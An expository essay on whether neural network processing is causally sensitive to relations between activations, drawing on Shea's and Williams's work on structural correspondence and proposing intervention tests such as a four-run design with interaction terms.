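# Causal sensitivity to relations between activations in neural networks

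## Activations, relations and why a matching structure proves little

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers, and each unit outputs a number. The list of numbers that a layer produces at one position in the input (such as one word of a sentence) is an activation. Relations between two activations include how far apart they are and how similar their directions are. A network has causal sensitivity to such a relation if changing the relation changes what the network computes next.

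The idea comes from the philosophy of cognitive science. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, developed it for brains and other systems whose internal states guide behaviour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applied it to the networks behind modern chatbots. Both were responding to the same problem. Researchers often find that the relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among things outside it, but this does not show that the system relies on the mirroring.

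If a layer has two units, each of its activations is a pair of numbers, which gives a point on graph paper. Likewise, each activation of a layer with n units is a point in n dimensions, with one axis per unit. A layer's activation space is the space of all the activations it could produce. In large language models this space has thousands of dimensions, too many to draw, but distance and direction mean the same thing there as on paper.

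Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it compares activations, computes a weight for each of the other positions, and adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The feed-forward part then transforms the activation at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

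Attention is therefore the part that combines activations from different positions. The feed-forward part processes only one list at a time, though by then that list may already contain information from several positions. Williams suggests that a comparison between two activations could happen in either part or across both, and leaves the question to experiment.

### Relations between activations

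Take three activations from a layer with two units:

v₁ = (3, 4), v₂ = (6, 8), v₃ = (4, −3)

The distance between v₁ and v₂ is 5, between v₁ and v₃ about 7.1, and between v₂ and v₃ about 11.2. Arrows from the origin to v₁ and v₂ point in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero, while the arrow to v₃ is at a right angle to both. An offset is the step from one point to another, so the offset from v₁ to v₂ is (3, 4) and the offset from v₁ to v₃ is (1, −7). The order of the points depends on the direction along which they are ranked. It is v₁, v₃, v₂ by their first number and v₃, v₁, v₂ by their second.

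Each of these facts involves more than one point, so knowing only that v₁ is (3, 4) is not enough to work out its distance from v₂. The same change can also preserve some relations and alter others. Adding 10 to every number in the example leaves all the distances, offsets and orders unchanged, but shrinks the right angle between v₁ and v₃ to about 21 degrees. A claim that a network uses "the geometry" of its activations is therefore incomplete unless it names the relation.

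Real models contain relations of all these kinds. Williams notes that words with similar meanings tend to produce nearby activations, so "country", "town" and "city" may form one cluster while "income", "payment" and "costs" form another some way off. He also describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained only on text, then compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional coordinate scheme for colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match with the colour scheme was modest but statistically significant.

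### Structural correspondence

Philosophers call a match of this kind a structural correspondence. Shea gives a definition that has four ingredients. On the inside there is a set of "vehicles", the internal items that might represent something (here, activations), and a relation V that holds between some of them. On the outside there is a set of things and a relation H that holds between some of those. A structural correspondence exists between V and H if there is a function f, a rule that assigns one outside thing to each vehicle and leaves none of the things out, such that for every pair of vehicles

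V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In words: two activations stand in the inner relation exactly when the things assigned to them stand in the outer one.

Let f assign Paris to v₁, London to v₂ and Rome to v₃. Let V be the relation of being less than 6 units apart in activation space, and let H be the relation of being less than 500 kilometres apart.

| Activations | Distance in activation space | Does V hold? | Cities under f | Distance on the ground | Does H hold? |
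|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | 5 | yes | Paris, London | about 340 km | yes |
| v₁, v₃ | about 7.1 | no | Paris, Rome | about 1,100 km | no |
| v₂, v₃ | about 11.2 | no | London, Rome | about 1,430 km | no |

The two "yes or no" columns agree in every row. (Each point is also within 6 units of itself, and each city within 500 kilometres of itself, so the formula holds for those pairs too.) The three distances between the activations are in the same order as those between the cities, but not in the same proportions. Rome is more than three times as far from Paris as London is, while v₃ is less than one and a half times as far from v₁ as v₂ is. So whether the three points correspond to the map of Europe depends on which relations go into the formula.

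The definition allows two activations to share a city. This suits language models, because the word "Paris" in two different sentences will usually produce two different activations.

### Why such mappings are cheap

The formula does not require the relations to be ordinary or f to be a sensible assignment, although both conditions held in the example. Shea (2013) explains why, step by step, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*.

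A one-to-one assignment always exists between two sets of the same size, because any way of pairing off their members counts as one. Shea gives the example of a function that maps the numbers 1 to 4 to Tibbles the cat, an orange on his desk, the sun and the Queen. Mathematically, this function is as legitimate as squaring. The number of possible pairings grows very fast with the size of the sets, from 6 for three activations and three cities to more than 3.6 million for ten of each.

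A matching relation is just as easy to construct. Suppose we assign the cities badly, with v₁ going to Rome, v₂ to London and v₃ to Paris. The correspondence fails, since v₁ and v₂ lie close together while Rome and London do not. We can repair it without moving any points by defining a new relation V* that holds between two activations whenever their assigned cities lie less than 500 kilometres apart. To find out whether V* holds of v₂ and v₃, we check the distance between London and Paris. They are close enough, so V* holds of v₂ and v₃ even though these are the two points furthest from each other, and the formula is true again.

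V* is a relation in the usual mathematical sense, a set of ordered pairs. Three activations make nine ordered pairs, counting each activation paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 such relations among them. Whichever outer relation and whichever of the six pairings we choose, one of the 512 will fit. Shea (2018) applies the same procedure to the dominance hierarchy of a group of macaques and reaches the same result.

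Shea's most memorable example is the Survey of India, the colonial mapping of the subcontinent. He observes that the pebbles scattered over Horse Guards Parade in London already bore a structural correspondence to India's settlements, mountains and rivers under certain mappings. The surveyors made a map on which separation on paper, a relation people readily respond to, matched distance on the ground, a relation that mattered to the colonial regime. Shea calls a correspondence with these two features exploitable, and the pebbles' correspondence did not have both.

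Not every reported correspondence is trivial. Shea stresses in the 2013 paper that a match is a very demanding condition once someone has specified the relations on both sides in advance. Abdou and colleagues compared ordinary similarity between activations with ordinary similarity between colours, rather than searching through arbitrary sets of pairs for one that fitted the colours. The match could have failed to appear, so findings like theirs need an explanation.

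A match between activations and colours may still have nothing to do with the model's use of colour relations. Williams raises the possibility of coincidence. The activations could also match a third structure that itself matches the colours. For example, people tend to use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model that tracks only how words occur together could end up with a fair copy of colour space as a by-product.

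It may also be that nothing responds to the matching relation at all. Williams borrows an example from Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), in which neurons differ slightly in colour and, under some mapping, their relative hues preserve a relation among things in the person's surroundings. Hue is a natural property, and an observer could verify the match with a microscope. Yet it is very implausible that any process in the brain takes the colour difference between two neurons as an input and produces an output that depends on it.

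Activations are a harder case than neuron colours because later layers undoubtedly respond to them. The only doubt is whether later layers also respond to the relations between activations. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are a closer comparison. Vervets have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually found higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so a relation on the three calls matches the relation "higher than" on the three predators. But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts to its sound without comparing it with the other two calls. Shea points out that each call affects behaviour but the relation between the calls does not.

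### Four ways to look inside a network

Researchers who want to know what activations contain, and what difference they make, rely on a few basic techniques.

A probe is a small, separate model trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as the latitude of a city mentioned in the text. If the probe succeeds on activations it was not trained on, the property is decodable from them. Decodable structure may still be inert, meaning that it plays no causal role in how the network does the task.

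An intervention is a change a researcher makes directly to an activation while the network runs, without changing the input. If this changes the output, later processing depended on something the researcher altered.

Ablation is an intervention that replaces an activation, or part of one, with zero, an average or a value from another input. If performance on a task then drops, the replaced part probably contributed to that task, although a drop can also come from giving the later layers values unlike any they normally receive.

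In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. For example, if the copied part encodes which country the input is about, and the second input asks for the capital of Poland, the network should answer with the capital of the country in the first input.

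With the last three techniques, a researcher goes beyond decoding by changing something and observing the effect. But a researcher can apply all three to activations one at a time and learn little about relations. Williams makes this criticism of a well-known 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues traced the downstream effects of intervening on particular activations. According to Williams, the study showed that those activations mattered but did not test whether relations between activations did.

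Two imaginary networks both contain the points v₁, v₂ and v₃ for Paris, London and Rome, and both judge whether two cities lie within 500 kilometres of each other. The first network calculates the distance between the two activations and answers "yes" if it is below 6. The second identifies each activation by its own coordinates and retrieves a stored answer for that pair of cities from a look-up table. The networks give the same correct answers, their activations have the same structural correspondence to the map, and a probe would decode the same locations from both. Ablation does not distinguish them either. Replacing v₁ with zeros makes both networks lose the correct answer about Paris and London, the first because the distance to v₂ grows from 5 to 10, the second because it has no entry for the point (0, 0). Yet only the first network uses the distance between the activations. A researcher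 who finds such a correspondence in a real network therefore still has to determine whether later processing depends on the relation between the activations or only on each activation by itself.

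## What it means for processing to be sensitive to a relation

Shea turns the two features that made the Survey of India's map useful into a general definition. A structural correspondence between an inner relation V and an outer relation H is exploitable by a system if

(i) processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V, and

(ii) H and the things it relates are significant for the system.

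"Significant" means relevant to the system's tasks. Roughly, Shea counts an outcome as a task if the system can reach it under varied conditions and if past success at reaching it explains why the system still behaves that way. The behavior may have persisted through evolution, learning from feedback or the survival of the individual.

Condition (i) already excludes most correspondences. The rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Processing in the hippocampus responds to which place cells activate which others, but not to where the cells sit in the tissue. The primary visual cortex is a less certain case. Its neurons have the same layout as the parts of the retina they respond to, but Shea notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether later processing is sensitive to that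 layout.

The definition applies to a system in its current state, and learning can change which relations its processing is sensitive to. A child who cannot yet count hears "one", "two" and "three" as sounds in no particular order. Once the child has memorized the sequence, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and later processing can use that order. Training can change a neural network in similar ways, so a result about one model may not hold for another, or for the same model after further training.

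A correspondence may also be exploitable without the system exploiting it. For the correspondence to be exploited, Shea also requires that the match between V and H help to explain how the system performs its tasks.

### Same relation, same effect

The word "systematically" in condition (i) implies two requirements. When the same relation holds between different pairs of activations, later processing should do the same thing with each pair. And if the relation comes in degrees, the effects should vary with the degree. Shea's example of the second requirement is a difference in when two neurons fire. Systematically sensitive processing would treat gaps of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds in an orderly way.

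Suppose a network estimates journey times between cities and contains the activations v₁ = (3, 4), v₂ = (6, 8) and v₃ = (4, −3). Its later layers calculate the distance d between two activations and double it:

estimated hours = 2 × d(vᵢ, vⱼ).

Another network stores a separate answer for each pair. The two networks give the same answers for every pair of the original three cities. They behave differently when a fourth city produces the activation v₄ = (6, 0), which is the same distance from v₁ as v₂ is (5 units) but in a different direction.

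| Pair | Distance | Network that calculates distance | Network with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | 5 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| v₁, v₃ | about 7.1 | 14.1 hours | 14.1 hours |
| v₂, v₃ | about 11.2 | 22.4 hours | 22.4 hours |
| v₁, v₄ | 5 | 10 hours | no entry |

The formula predicts the output for a pair the network has never received. Shea suggests that one way to understand systematic sensitivity is that V should be a "projectable" property in a law describing how the system works. A property is projectable if observing some cases that have it supports predictions about other cases.

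A network can depend on a relation without doing so systematically. Suppose the first network halves its estimate when two activations are within 6 units of each other, but only if one of them is v₁. Distance then affects the output, but someone who knew only the distance could not predict how. In a real network, some variation between pairs is almost certain. Shea sets no threshold for how much variation is too much, and says only that what counts as systematic will depend on the type of processing.

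The claim must also be about the right relation. A network that answers "yes" whenever two activations are less than 6 units apart, and "no" otherwise, is systematically sensitive to whether they are within that distance, but not to degrees of distance, because it gives the same answer at 1 unit as at 5.

### Effects inside the network and success outside it

Williams divides the question of whether a language model exploits a correspondence into two. The causal sensitivity question is whether the internal relation causally affects the model's later processing. The success relevance question is whether the model's success at its tasks depends on how closely the internal relation corresponds to a particular structure outside the model.

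Causal sensitivity is close to Shea's condition (i), although Williams does not explicitly require the effects to be systematic. Success relevance is a stronger requirement than condition (ii), since H could matter to a system whose success did not depend on the match between V and H. It is closer to the requirement that distinguishes exploited correspondences from merely exploitable ones.

Williams gives a deliberately extreme example in which the distances between points in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. If the frog's brain calculated with the distances between activations, it would be causally sensitive to them, but the asteroids would not help explain why the frog's behaviour succeeds.

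Success relevance also depends on the system's task, which is disputed for language models. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals correctly, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. The model's internals are the same under both descriptions, so its causal sensitivity to a given relation is also the same. Researchers can therefore investigate causal sensitivity by experimenting on the network, without first settling what its task is.

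Those experiments have to concern relations, however, so Williams does not accept the tracing study by Meng and colleagues as an answer. Suppose a researcher moves v₁ from (3, 4) to (0, 4) and the output changes. The move also increases the distance between v₁ and v₂ from 5 to about 7.2, so the output could have changed because of v₁'s new value or because of the new distance.

### Signals that nothing compares

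A system can have an orderly set of internal or external states without using the relations among them. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, gives vervet alarm calls as the simplest case. The calls do not vary in step with anything about the predators, and the system would work equally well with one call or with thirteen, each handled by a separate mechanism. Shea calls such a system nominal.

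Honeybees have a more orderly system. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the other bees fly off in search of it. The angle of the dance indicates the direction, and the number of waggles indicates the distance. If each waggle stands for 100 metres, three waggles send the others 300 metres away and four send them 400. Dances with similar numbers of waggles therefore stand for similar distances, and the same rule gives the distance for every dance.

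Shea, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, calls this property organization. One advantage is that a four-waggle dance would still send bees to the right place even if bees had never found nectar at exactly 400 metres while the dance was evolving. Another is that small errors do little harm, since a slightly wrong signal produces a flight of roughly the right length.

Yet on the standard account of the dance, each bee responds to one dance at a time. No bee compares two dances, so the relation between them has no effect on where any bee flies. On a map, by contrast, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns. Shea reserves the term "structural representation" for cases like the map, in which a relation between parts of a representation has content of its own, and calls the bee dance "merely organized".

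Shea (2023) observes that activations in deep neural networks are usually organized. Researchers should therefore be cautious about treating orderly geometry as evidence that processing is sensitive to relations between activations. A layer that applies one smooth function to each activation separately will tend to treat nearby activations alike, just as a bee flies similar distances after three waggles and after four. One would expect words for similar colours to produce similar activations even if the network processed each activation separately. An intervention may not settle the question either. If a researcher nudges the activation for "navy" towards the one for "turquoise" and the model begins to treat navy more like turquoise, a function of that one activation could explain the result.

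Organization can also be weaker than the geometry suggests. For example, later layers might divide activation space into ten regions and respond only to which region an activation falls in. The distance between two activations in the same region would then have no effect on the output.

### Sequences of place cells

Shea's main example of a relation that does affect later processing is a relation between place cells. Place cells do not qualify just because they respond to location. A rat could learn to press a lever whenever the cell for the top-right corner of its enclosure fires, and this would involve no relation between that cell and any other.

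The important relation is between cells for neighbouring places, which tend to activate one another. Rats probably acquire these links by exploring, since walking through neighbouring places makes the corresponding cells fire in sequence. When a rat is resting, the cells can fire without input about where it is, often in the order of a route it has taken before. Before the rat sets off, they can also fire in the order of the route it is about to take, often towards food.

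Shea thinks the evidence suggests that rats use such sequences to plan. He describes a simplified procedure in which several sequences run from the rat's current location to the food, the brain selects the shortest, and the rat follows it. In most models, the search instead spreads through many cells in parallel. In both cases, the links between cells represent nearness between places.

This procedure meets both conditions for an exploitable correspondence. V is the relation of one cell activating another, and the brain treats each instance as one step of a route, whichever two cells are involved. The number of steps also matters by degrees, since the brain selects a sequence of three over one of five. H is nearness between places, which is significant for an animal trying to reach food. On Shea's account, when the cell for one place activates the cell for another, that activation represents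 that the two places are close together.

| Signals | Do similar signals stand for similar things? | Does a relation between signals affect what happens next? | Shea's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vervet alarm calls | no | no | nominal |
| Honeybee dances | yes | no | merely organized |
| Sequences of place cells | yes | yes | structural representation |

The case for putting the place cells in the last row depends on whether rats choose routes in roughly this way. The recorded sequences fit the hypothesis, but the relation matters only if the rat selects among them, and Shea introduces that step as a supposition.

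### A relation between activations, or an activation about a relation

A language model that reads "Paris is north of Rome" might produce a single activation that encodes "north of". A probe could find this activation, and removing it could worsen the model's answers. That would show that the model depends on this activation, but not that it depends on any relation between its activation for Paris and its activation for Rome.

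The two can also occur one after the other. When both eyes focus on an object, their lines of sight converge more sharply the closer the object is. Shea describes a simplified brain circuit in which the firing rate A tracks the angle of the left eye, the rate B tracks the angle of the right eye, and a third rate is the difference between them:

C = |A − B|.

If A is 30 and B is 22, C is 8. Raising both A and B by 5 leaves C at 8, so the step that produces C is sensitive to the difference between the two rates and not to their particular values. Later processing, such as the control of a reaching movement, may depend only on C. An experimenter would then find sensitivity to the relation between A and B at the step that produces C, but only a single quantity carrying the result at the next stage.

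The circuit also shows that sensitivity to a relation does not guarantee structural representation. A and B represent the directions of the eyes, and C indicates how far away the object is. Distance is not a relation between the two eye directions, so Shea does not count this as a structural representation.

An output can depend on two activations without depending on a relation of the intended kind. In the 2023 paper, Shea discusses a neuron that adds the firing rates of two others, in a circuit the brain could use to add up quantities. If the two fire at rates of 20 and 30, the third fires at 50. Shea holds that the two rates are simply inputs and that no relation between them figures in the causal description. Raising both rates by 5 raises the output to 60 but leaves the difference between them at 10, so a researcher could easily rule out sensitivity to the difference.

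The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because summing to 50 is also a mathematical relation between the two rates. Raising one rate and lowering the other by the same amount would preserve it. A researcher can still establish which of the specified relations predicts the output when the individual activations vary.

### Thermometers and maps

The distinction between organization and structural representation has opponents. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that it does not mark two kinds of representation at all. In an analog representation, some physical magnitude rises or falls with the magnitude it represents. The column of liquid in a thermometer is taller when the temperature is higher, so the mapping m from temperatures to heights preserves order:

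if a < b, then m(a) < m(b).

A photograph does something similar in two dimensions. Moving left in the photograph corresponds to moving left in the scene, and lighter points in the photograph correspond to lighter points in the scene. Maley concludes that thermometers, photographs and maps all preserve relations among magnitudes, and differ mainly in how many dimensions they have. If so, there seems to be as much reason to call a bee dance structural as there is to call a sequence of place cells structural.

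This classification doesn't settle whether processing is causally sensitive to a relation. Suppose two devices are connected to the same thermometer. One turns on a heater whenever the column is below 18 centimetres. The other records the column's height and sounds an alarm if it rises by more than 5 centimetres in an hour. The thermometer preserves the order of temperatures in both cases, but only the second device responds to a relation between two heights.

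Maley's position allows for this difference. He recommends keeping representations separate from the computations that operate on them. He explains that a system could exploit a correspondence through a mechanism that detects a relation between two representations and can then infer the matching relation between the things they represent. A test for causal sensitivity looks for this mechanism, whether the representation is called analog or structural.

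Classifying something as a structural representation does not show that later processing uses its structure. Maley counts the layout of the primary visual cortex as a structural representation, but also reports the philosopher Marc Artiga's point that the layout may play no role in later processing and may be a by-product of, for example, saving energy as the brain develops. Maley also describes nearby place cells as representing nearby locations. According to Shea, place cells are not laid out that way in the hippocampus, and the relation that matters is which cells activate which. Someone who looked only for preserved order could therefore pick out the wrong relation.

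### Activations that never occur together

A more serious challenge concerns activation spaces. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that neuroscientists have not yet observed any structural representations in the brain. He relies on four conditions for structural representation from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. A vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, and this similarity must guide the system's actions towards the target. The similarity must be able to guide action even when the target is not affecting the vehicle. The system must also be able to detect when the representation is wrong.

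Facchin takes the similarity condition to require that the parts of a single vehicle map onto the parts of the target, as the dots on a map correspond to towns. Each point in an activation space is a separate response, possibly to a different thing. Researchers often study such spaces with representational similarity analysis, which tabulates the distance between each pair of responses. These distances may mirror people's judgments of how similar the objects are. Facchin accepts that such a match is a structural similarity but denies that it satisfies the condition, because it holds across many responses and not within a single vehicle.

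The objection also raises a problem for causal sensitivity. While a group of neurons is responding to a face, its response to a house does not exist. A state that does not exist cannot help cause what happens next, so it is hard to see how the distance between the two responses could.

Shea's partial answer is that the parts of a structural representation need not be active at the same time. Place cells, for example, fire one after another. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Cummins, a pin running along a slot in a card steers a driverless car. The wheels turn right where the slot bends right. The pin is at only one point at a time, but the spatial relations along the card determine where it will be after the car has moved a given distance, and so which way the car turns.

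In these examples, something lasting connects the parts, either the card or the links between place cells. The same must be true when a person sees two pictures in succession and judges how similar they are. Shea supposes that the brain measures the distance between the two patterns of activity, which requires some trace of the first to last until the second arrives. He cites evidence that idiosyncrasies in a person's similarity judgments correlate with idiosyncrasies in the distances between that person's brain responses. This makes his supposition plausible, although the evidence is only correlational.

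A relation between two activations can have effects only if both activations, or a trace of each, are available to the same later step. A transformer can meet this requirement when two words occur in the same text, because attention draws on activations at several positions, but not when the activations come from separate runs. Abdou and colleagues gave their models separate prompts for the different colour words, so the distances they measured were between activations from different runs and could not have had effects in either run. At most, they indicate what the distances might be if both words appeared in one text.

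A network's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, might instead contain a substitute for an absent activation, and later processing could compare the current activation with that substitute. The network would then be sensitive to a relation between an activation and a weight, which is a different claim and needs its own test.

Facchin considers the reply that one place cell's tendency to activate another is a functional relation, and that changing it would change how the brain turns inputs into outputs. His separate objection is that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so he denies that each cell maps onto one place. Shea allows that an approximate correspondence can still explain success. Facchin answers that a map can tolerate a few such failures but not failures nearly everywhere. Their dispute is about the match with the outside world, and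 so about success relevance. Even if two cells also respond to smells, one can still activate the other and affect later processing.

### Relations created by the reader

Letting researchers define the inner relation however they like creates a different problem. In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), Randy Gallistel counted a correspondence even when only "an interpretive code" creates it. Written numerals, for example, have no physical order, but a system that interprets them can map them onto masses. Shea objects that this would also count systems that work like a look-up table.

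Suppose a network judges whether two cities are close by looking up a stored answer for each pair. We can define a relation V† that holds between two activations exactly when the network answers "yes" to them. The network's output then matches V† perfectly. If V† is an acceptable relation, this look-up table passes the test for sensitivity to a relation, and so does any other network that gives answers about pairs.

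Shea replies that V must exist independently of how later processing uses the activations. Later processing determines which of the many independent relations make a difference, but it cannot create the relation to which it is supposedly sensitive. Distance meets this requirement because anyone can calculate it from the two lists of numbers without running the later layers. V† fails because the network's answer is what makes it hold between two activations.

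A researcher who proposes distance can therefore calculate that v₁ and v₄ are 5 units apart and predict the output before seeing it, whereas one who proposes V† has to run the network to find out whether V† holds. One could replace V† with a complicated formula on the coordinates that happens to match every stored answer. This formula would technically satisfy Shea's reply, but there would be no reason to expect it to work on new pairs, and the requirement that effects be systematic would rule it out once it failed.

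### How a similarity can make a difference

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue that an internal relation's similarity to something outside the network can have effects, even though the outside things, such as cities, do not act on anything inside it. They rely on an interventionist account of causation, which Facchin summarises. On this account, one thing is causally relevant to another if intervening on the first would change the second. For example, making a map less like the terrain makes its user more likely to get lost, so the similarity is causally relevant to the user's success.

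Facchin describes two ways to make a map less similar to its terrain. One dot could stand for both Paris and Rome, or the map could put Rome north of Paris. Either change would make a traveller less likely to arrive, because the map would match the terrain less well.

Shea uses the same idea to choose between rival correspondences, favoring the one whose accuracy makes the most difference to success. He applies this to an experiment in which people learned to transform one bird silhouette into another. The birds varied in leg length and neck length, and distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to similarity on the two dimensions together. Shea reasons that a closer match with both dimensions would help people most, a closer match with leg length alone would help less, and a closer match with the overall size of the picture would hardly help. He offers this as a judgment,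 since nobody altered the brain activity to test it.

The interventionist account explains what it would be for a similarity to matter, but changing either of the things compared can disrupt the similarity. If London moved a thousand kilometres further from Paris, a network that calculates the distance between its activations would still classify the cities as close, and so would a network that looks up a stored answer. Both would become less accurate, although only the first uses the distance. The informative interventions are therefore those on the activations themselves, and they must change the distance in a way that an experimenter can distinguish from the change to each activation's own coordinates.

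## How to change a relation separately from the activations that stand in it

Changing the distance between two activations requires moving at least one of them, and the same is true of changing angles, offsets and orders. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, face the same problem when they argue that a map's similarity to its terrain can have effects. A sceptic could say that the map's structure causes all of those effects and that its similarity to the terrain causes none.

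They reply that the degree of match between a rat's internal map and a maze predicts how well the rat will do there. Rewiring the map in a given way might help the rat in one maze, hinder it in another and make no difference in a third, so the new wiring alone does not predict the rat's success.

The same argument applies to two activations inside a network. Suppose later layers compute the dot product of two activations, which is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. Moving one activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0 if the other activation is (1, 0), but raises it from 0 to 1 if the other is (0, 1). The moved activation alone is not enough to predict whether the output will rise or fall, but its relation to the other activation is.

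### Interventions that change several things at once

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can intervene on a property like distance. Their doubt rests on a strict definition of intervention, which Baumgartner sets out in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. An intervention on X, meant to test whether X causes Y, may affect Y only through X. It must also be independent of any cause of Y that doesn't act through X.

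Baumgartner applies the definition to the mind. A decision cannot change without some change in the brain state that underlies it, and the brain state has its own route to the resulting action. So nothing counts as an intervention on the decision, and by this definition the decision cannot be a cause. The same reasoning would rule out distances as causes, because any change to the distance between a and b changes a or b, and each of them may have its own route to the output.

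Woodward, who proposed the definition, answers in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner illustrates this with cholesterol. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease, high-density cholesterol prevents it, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. Nobody can vary the total while holding both parts constant, and it would be a mistake to try. Woodward therefore allows an intervention on a variable to change whatever that variable depends on. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses this idea to explain how a mechanism is related to its parts without one causing the other.

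The dispute over mental causes continues. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) developed what they consider the strongest version of the argument against mental causes and a new way to overcome it. But the dispute does not threaten the claim that distances can be causes. Baumgartner objects to the cholesterol example because total cholesterol is nothing over and above its two parts, while some philosophers take a decision to be something more than the brain state. Distance is like total cholesterol in this respect, since it is nothing over and above the coordinates.

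Woodward's more permissive definition also has a problem, which *The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard, 2023) illustrates with a court that convicts only if all three of its judges vote to convict. The first judge gets nervous whenever she votes to convict, even if she never learns the verdict. Changing her vote can change the verdict, and it also changes how nervous she is, so the permissive definition counts the verdict as a cause of her nervousness. An experimenter who moves one activation and attributes the effect to its distance from another activation can make the same mistake.

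Further changes to the votes would reveal the error. If the second judge switches to acquittal, the verdict changes but the first judge stays nervous. If the second judge always votes to acquit, the first judge's vote does not affect the verdict, but it still affects how nervous she is. Experimenters can make both kinds of change to activations. They cannot set a, b and the distance independently, but they can set a and b independently, which is enough to detect this kind of error.

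### The four conditions

The experimenter starts with activations a and b and chooses replacements a′ and b′. The replacements must stand in the same relation to each other as a and b do, while the mixed pairs (a′, b) and (a, b′) must not. The experimenter then runs the network four times:

1. with a and b unchanged;
2. with a′ in place of a;
3. with b′ in place of b;
4. with both replacements.

Let f(a, b) be the output for a pair, such as the probability of answering "yes". If later processing depends on the two activations only through a relation R, there is some function g such that

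f(a, b) = g(R(a, b)).

Pairs of activations in the same relation must then produce the same output. Changing either activation alone can change the output, but changing both in the fourth run, in a way that preserves the relation, must restore the original output.

For example, let a = b = (1, 0) and a′ = b′ = (0, 1). The table compares four "readers", which are ways later layers might use the two activations. Subscripts mark coordinates, so a₁ is the first number in a.

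| Reader | Output | (a, b) | (a′, b) | (a, b′) | (a′, b′) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Conjunction | 1 if a₁ and b₁ are both above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | a₁ + b₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | a₁ − b₁ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fourth run distinguishes the dot-product reader from the conjunction reader. In the first three, both readers go from 1 to 0 when either activation changes. In the fourth, the dot product returns to 1 because the two activations match again, while the conjunction stays at 0 because neither activation passes its own check.

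The last column contains a common statistical measure, the interaction term:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

This quantity is zero if changing a has the same effect whichever version of b is present. For the dot product it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, for the conjunction 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the additive reader 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A nonzero value alone does not show that a network is sensitive to a relation between the activations. The conjunction reader gives a nonzero value because it combines the results of two separate checks, one on each activation, but it never compares a with b.

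An interaction of zero doesn't rule out sensitivity to a relation either. The difference reader depends only on the signed difference between the two activations' first coordinates, which is a relation between them, yet its interaction term is zero. Its outputs still follow the pattern that matters, changing after each single intervention and returning to the original value after the joint one.

The interaction term also depends on the scale of the output. Squaring the additive reader's outputs gives 4, 1, 1 and 0, with an interaction of 2, the same as for the dot product. The last step of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities, can also create or remove an interaction. An output that returns to its starting value still does so after rescaling, because equal outputs remain equal.

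### Degrees of the relation and new pairs

A network with four stored answers could also produce 1, 0, 0 and 1. To rule this out, the experimenter can vary the relation gradually, keeping a at (1, 0) and rotating b away from it by 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The dot product then falls smoothly from 1 to 0.87, 0.5 and 0.

A smooth fall in the output does not show that the reader is sensitive to the relation either. With a at (1, 0), the dot product equals b's first coordinate, so a reader that used only that coordinate would produce the same four numbers. The experimenter also has to turn both activations together, which keeps the angle between them at zero.

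| Reader | Turning b alone by 0, 30, 60, 90 degrees | Turning both by 0, 30, 60, 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| First coordinate of b only | 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0 |
| Additive | 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1 | 2, 1.73, 1, 0 |
| Conjunction | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Only the dot product follows the relation when b moves alone and stays constant when the pair moves together.

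The transfer test checks Shea's requirement that sensitivity be systematic. The experimenter uses some pairs to estimate how the output depends on the relation, then predicts the output for other pairs. For example, if both activations are (−1, 0), the dot-product reader gives 1 again, the conjunction reader gives 0, the additive reader gives −2, and a table of stored answers has no entry. The fairest comparison is with predictions based on each activation's own coordinates, since those may also hold for new pairs.

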